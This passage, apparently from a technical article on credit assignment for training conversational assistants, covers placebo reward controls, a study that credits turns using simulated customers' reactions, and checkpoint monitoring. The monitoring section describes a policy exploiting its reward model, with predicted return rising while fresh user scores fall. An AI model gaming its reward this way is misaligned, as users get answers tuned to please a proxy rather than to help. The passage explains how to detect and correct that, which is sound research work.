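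Suppose the rewards in the ticket conversation are 2, 7 and 0. Shifting them by one turn gives 0, 2 and 7, which puts the largest reward on the sign-off. Shuffling them might give 7, 0 and 2, and making them uniform gives 3, 3 and 3. The total is 9 each time. If training on the real rewards doesn't beat training on uniform ones, the split didn't help. If it beats uniform rewards but not shuffled ones, the gain probably came from the variation in the rewards rather than their placement.

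An improvement over the untrained model is weak evidence that the rewards were good, because random rewards can also produce one. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained 16 copies of a model on arithmetic problems with rewards assigned at random. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, and the best copy reached 57%. An earlier version of the same model gained only 2.9 points from the same answers and rewards, so the gains depended heavily on the state of the model before training. They also varied so much between copies that a single run with random rewards could overstate or understate the typical gain. Nobody has shown that random rewards improve conversations in the same way.

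Wang found a related effect after replacing the reward with an extra exercise in which the model learned to write out the correct prediction. In one matched set of runs, models trained to write meaningless text succeeded 78.8% of the time on average, compared with 68.6% for models trained to write the correct predictions.

### Credit from the next user turn

In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a test of turn credit that included placebos. Their assistants used software tools to handle requests from a customer played by a language model. With each message, the simulated customer produced a hidden label for what it was doing. Confirming a proposal, ending the conversation or supplying a requested fact counted as +1 for the assistant's preceding turn. Asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing the goal counted as −1, and vague replies counted as 0.

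The researchers compared each label with the labels at the same turn number in other attempts at the same request. A program checked the final outcome, and they added only half of the credit from the labels to the credit from the outcome so that the outcome would dominate.

Over three training runs, an eight-billion-parameter model's average success rate on nine sets of tasks was 40.6%, up from 34.7% with training on the outcome alone. A 14-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 42.5% to 52.7%. The largest gains were in telecom support, where customers change settings on their own phones and report what happened, so their next message often shows whether the last instruction worked. Some results in retail got worse.

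The table shows the placebo test, with one run of the smaller model for each kind of credit.

| Turn credit | All nine sets (%) | Telecom (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | 34.7 | 30.3 |
| Next user turn, weight 0.5 | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| Next user turn, weight 0.1 | 36.8 | 45.6 |
| Shifted by one turn | 33.9 | 29.4 |
| Randomised | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| Sign reversed | 15.1 | 17.1 |

The runs with shifted and randomised credit lost the whole gain and ended slightly below training on the outcome alone. This is good evidence that the content and timing of the reactions mattered, although each of these versions was run only once. In the main experiment, the three outcome-only runs differed by half a point and the three runs with turn credit by about two, so a gap of five or more is unlikely to be chance. But runs with random credit may vary more. The shifted run also left some banking tasks unfinished,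 which counted as failures, but this probably had little effect because the other versions solved only about 3% of those tasks.

The labels would be harder to get from real users, who don't state their intentions. The labels can also mislead, because a needless question gets +1 if the customer answers it and a correct refusal gets −1 if the customer objects.

### Monitoring and stopping

The reward model's own estimate of progress can't reveal that the policy is exploiting it. The company therefore needs ratings from randomly chosen users who talk to each checkpoint, as in this example on a ten-point scale:

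| Checkpoint | Predicted return | Fresh user score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Halfway | 8.1 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| End | 9.0 | 7.1 | 1.9 |

Training should stop at the last checkpoint, and the company should go back to the halfway one. The reward model predicted a rise of 0.9 points, but users' average rating fell by 0.3, from 7.4 to 7.1. With 100 ratings per checkpoint and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.35. The fall alone could therefore be chance, but the 1.2-point gap between the predicted and actual change is more than three standard errors, which is reason enough to stop. Confirming the fall would take about 560 ratings per checkpoint. The company should also collect new ratings for the halfway checkpoint before releasing it, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to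 be too high.

The next step is to read the last checkpoint's conversations that had a high predicted return but a low user score, and find the turns with the highest predicted reward. Comparing the two checkpoints on the number of turns, words per reply, clarifying questions, apologies and farewells may show what the policy has learned to exploit. If the return rose because conversations got longer, the remedy is to centre the rewards or limit the number of turns. If a phrase or habit gets too much reward, the reward model needs refitting on conversations that contain it.

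It also helps to track how much the turn rewards still vary, because a model can learn little from rewards that are nearly always positive. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, Zhao and colleagues saw the share of favourable reactions rise from 70% in the first third to 83% in the last, while the share of turns with any non-zero credit fell from 86% to 83%. Abilities outside the conversations also need checking. After the training in *EIBench*, scores on a mathematics competition fell from 70.0 to 67.9 for the smaller model and from 73.3 to 69.6 for the larger one, although most other abilities barely changed.

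### Choosing a method by the available data

When conversation ratings are the only labels, a good starting point is to give every turn the same credit, which is hard to beat without further information. The next step is to copy each conversation's rating to all its turns and train a reward model to predict it from the full history. The changes in the model's predictions between turns can then serve as turn rewards with a small weight, but they are worth keeping only if they do better than equal credit with new users. Randomising a common decision, such as whether to ask a clarifying question, will probably improve the rewards more than a more elaborate way of splitting the ratings.

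**Ratings and a few turn labels.** A few hundred conversations with turn labels are more useful for choosing between methods than for training, and some of them should be set aside for the final check described earlier. With labels for tens of thousands of turns, a joint model like Amazon's becomes practical.

**Ratings and reactions.** The reactions should serve as training labels for a reward model that reads only the text up to the response, as Lee and colleagues did with facial expressions. The ratings should stay in the loss. Reactions should get more weight when users can see at once whether a response worked, and less in social chat or advice, where a pleasing answer may be a bad one.

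A training run with a simulated user can reward each reply for the change in that user's state, subtract the conversation's average reward from each of these rewards, and add the results to the final score. The policy should be tested with a simulator built on a different model, then with real users, because it will also learn the preferences of the simulator that trained it.
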